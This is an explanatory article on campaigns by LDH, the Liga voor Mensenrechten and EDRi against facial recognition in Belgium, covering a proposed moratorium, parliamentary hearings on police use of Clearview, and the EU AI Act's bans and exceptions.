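Reclaim Your Face is a European coalition against biometric mass surveillance, led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). On 17 February 2021, campaigners launched a petition for an EU ban, Reuters' *EU civil rights groups want ban on biometric surveillance ahead of new laws* (2021) reported. The petition was a European Citizens' Initiative, which obliges the European Commission to respond if enough people sign. The campaigners needed a million signatures from at least seven EU countries within a year, according to Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*, but did not get them.

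The campaign launched six months before BuzzFeed's second report, so it was not a reaction to the confirmed Belgian searches. Reclaim Your Face's *Protect My Face* lists LDH as one of several dozen "campaign partners", while the Liga voor Mensenrechten is a member of EDRi itself. It is not clear how much of the coalition's work LDH did.

LDH had a more direct role in Protect My Face, a campaign it launched in March 2023 with the Liga and six other organisations based in Brussels. Their petition asked the Brussels regional parliament to ban facial recognition "in public places and for identification purposes" and to give the organisations a hearing, according to EDRi's *Protect My Face* (2023). They argued that the technology "would make us permanently identifiable and monitored", as translated in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition and AI get the evil eye from community groups*.

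The petition also covers an officer who uploads a photograph to a service like Clearview if the words "and for identification purposes" add a second ban, but not if they only describe what the cameras are for. Biometric Update understood them as a second ban.

EDRi cited the airport and Clearview cases as examples of secretive facial recognition affecting people in and around Brussels. They are awkward examples for a regional petition because the Brussels Parliament could not have prevented either. The airport is in Zaventem, just outside the Brussels Region, and the Clearview searches began in The Hague. Both cases involved the federal police, whose powers the federal parliament controls. The Brussels Parliament probably has more influence over street cameras, because the region's IT centre pools images from the local police zones.

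EDRi also wrote that the federal police had used Clearview "despite a warning" from their oversight body, but the COC's formal warning about Clearview came two years after the last search. EDRi may have meant the airport decision, which the COC adopted on 16 September 2019, four weeks before the Europol taskforce met. The timing would then fit, but the COC addressed that decision to the airport police, and it concerned a different system.

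The campaign's announcements give no signature count, and it is unclear whether the Brussels Parliament held a hearing or a vote.

### A moratorium or supervised trials?

The federal parliament already had a more modest proposal before it. On 16 June 2020, Vanden Burre, Soors and De Smet (2020) called for a three-year halt to facial recognition software on fixed and mobile security cameras, in public and private places, in *Proposition de résolution pour la mise en place d'un moratoire*. Vanden Burre and Soors were Greens, and De Smet belonged to DéFI, a small French-speaking party. No evidence shows that LDH contributed to the text. As a resolution, it would have put political pressure on the government without changing the law.

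The three members relied heavily on the airport trial. The airport police had stopped testing in March 2017 because the system produced so many false matches. It had particular trouble with skin colour and glasses, and to a lesser extent with beards and moustaches. Vanden Burre and colleagues added American evidence, including a 2018 test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched members of Congress with people charged with crimes.

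They also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier at length, although he thinks banning facial recognition is the wrong approach. He argued that little would change if a ban led companies and governments to identify people by their phones instead. He wanted rules on when anyone may identify people without their knowledge, and on how data about them may be combined and sold. His argument supports a pause to write such rules better than it supports a permanent ban.

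In March 2020, days after Belgian media first linked the country's police to Clearview, minister Philippe De Backer told Vanden Burre that Belgian law did not let public authorities use facial recognition cameras. He regretted that the European Commission had dropped the idea of a moratorium. According to the proposal, however, Interior Minister Pieter De Crem wanted to introduce the technology. This supports Kris Verduyckt's later recollection that De Crem had been enthusiastic, and suggests that the government had no common position.

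The moratorium came up again at the hearing of 9 March 2022 on the COC's report. The Socialist Hervé Rigot and the Greens supported it. Yngvild Ingels, of the Flemish nationalist N-VA, suggested a legal framework for trials under the COC's supervision. Tim Vandenput, of the Flemish liberal party Open Vld, agreed with her. He feared that under a moratorium the police would keep using the technology, but without rules. According to Chanson, his party had been working on a change to the Police Function Act for a year and a half. The Christian Democrats and the far-right Vlaams Belang also wanted the police to have modern tools, within the law.

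The hearing was about Clearview, but both camps' proposals focused on cameras. The proposed moratorium covered only security cameras, so as worded it would not have stopped DJSOC from uploading photographs to a website. Vandenput's example of a useful trial was a camera system that would check people entering Belgium against the national terrorism database. Such a system would scan everyone who arrives, whereas DJSOC searched for particular faces.

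The COC gave the moratorium qualified support. Schuermans said a limited pause could be useful if someone used the time to study existing systems, including those abroad, though he had seen no sign of such studies. He also wondered how long a moratorium should last, now that the proposal was almost two years old. But he pointed out that parliament could write rules for trials during a moratorium, so members did not really have to choose between the two.

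He was less confident that the police were ready. Some forces had switched on ordinary cameras without the municipal council's required approval, and others had begun experimenting on their own because the federal police could not give them enough technical support. This makes supervised trials seem less safe than Ingels and Vandenput suggested.

It is unclear whether the Chamber voted on the moratorium. If it did not, the proposal lapsed when parliament was dissolved before the June 2024 elections.

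### The AI Act and the call of January 2025

The EU's AI Act has since changed the law on both kinds of facial recognition. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, the indiscriminate copying of faces from the internet or camera footage. This describes Clearview's method almost exactly, and the ban has no exception for police work or child protection. The ban applies most clearly to the company that builds the database. It is less clear whether an officer who only searches the database is "using" a prohibited system, but a police force would struggle to defend such searches.

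The Act also prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The police can use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and a country may keep live recognition completely illegal.

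That choice was open in Belgium in January 2025. That month, days before the EU rules took effect, LDH and the Liga called for a complete ban on real-time facial recognition, according to The Brussels Times' *'Unacceptable risk'* (2025). They were also responding to a bill to let the police use the technology, which the outgoing justice minister, Paul Van Tigchelt, had proposed in December 2024. His party, Open Vld, had favoured supervised trials in 2022.

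The two associations called the EU exceptions "very vague" and said that they could cover anything from illegal dumping to membership of targeted groups. Dumping could qualify, because the Act's list of serious crimes includes environmental crime, but only if the maximum sentence in national law is high enough. The exception for serious crimes is narrower than "very vague" implies, because it has a closed list of crimes, a minimum penalty and a requirement for prior approval. The associations' criticism is stronger for the exception on threats, where the police have to judge what might be about to happen.

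LDH and the Liga also asked for a parliamentary debate with experts and civil society. This is LDH's latest known position. A new government under Bart De Wever of N-VA took office in February 2025, and it is not clear whether it has taken up Van Tigchelt's bill or what it plans instead.

### Does Clearview strengthen the case for a ban?

The Clearview case supports some of the campaigners' arguments much better than others. Their demands are mainly about cameras in public places, and Belgian officers did not film or photograph anyone to use Clearview.

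EDRi argues that biometric mass surveillance does particular harm to racialised, queer and homeless people, among others, and LDH and the Liga fear closer surveillance of groups that the police already treat as suspect. The airport trial's difficulties with skin colour are relevant evidence on discrimination, but the Clearview searches are not, because nobody kept the results and nobody can tell whether the software worked worse for some people than for others.

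EDRi also warns of a "chilling effect", in which people may stay away from demonstrations if they expect cameras to recognise them. DJSOC's searches are not evidence of this effect, because it was looking for abusers and victims. But a ban limited to live recognition would leave a gap, because Clearview searches stored images. An officer could upload a news photograph of a demonstration the next day and use it to identify protesters.

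Clearview is most useful to the campaigners as an example of how pictures posted for one purpose are used for another. LDH and the Liga made a political version of this argument when they asked what an authoritarian government might do with facial recognition. In Hungary, for example, a law allows police to use it even for minor offences such as taking part in the Budapest Pride parade, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*. AlgorithmWatch considers this a breach of the AI Act. Such a government would find the technology harder to misuse if the police had never installed it, although a government prepared to break EU law could also repeal a national ban.

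The Clearview searches were already illegal, and the officers made them anyway. A clear ban might have helped, since DJSOC's managers seem not to have understood that the law prohibited the searches. But someone would still have had to discover them, and the COC learned of them only through leaks from the company. Supervised trials would have the same weakness if officers did not log their searches or their superiors did not report them.

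The best argument for regulated use is the work DJSOC was doing, since a name could have led the police to a child in danger. EDRi's account of the Belgian searches leaves out this purpose, which makes a total ban seem easier to justify than it is. However, the police reported no useful result, though such a small trial is weak evidence of what the tool could achieve.

Eva Platteau, a Green who had raised the moratorium at the hearing, also said that tracking down the perpetrators was important. She asked whether Europol could develop its own database or software, so that the police would not depend on an American company. Schuermans replied that Europol was a "believer" in facial recognition and was working on its own system, though he did not know how far along it was. With such a system, public authorities would hold the pictures. But unless Europol copied Clearview's methods, the system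 would contain far fewer faces, and a child whom no police force has yet identified may well be missing from it.
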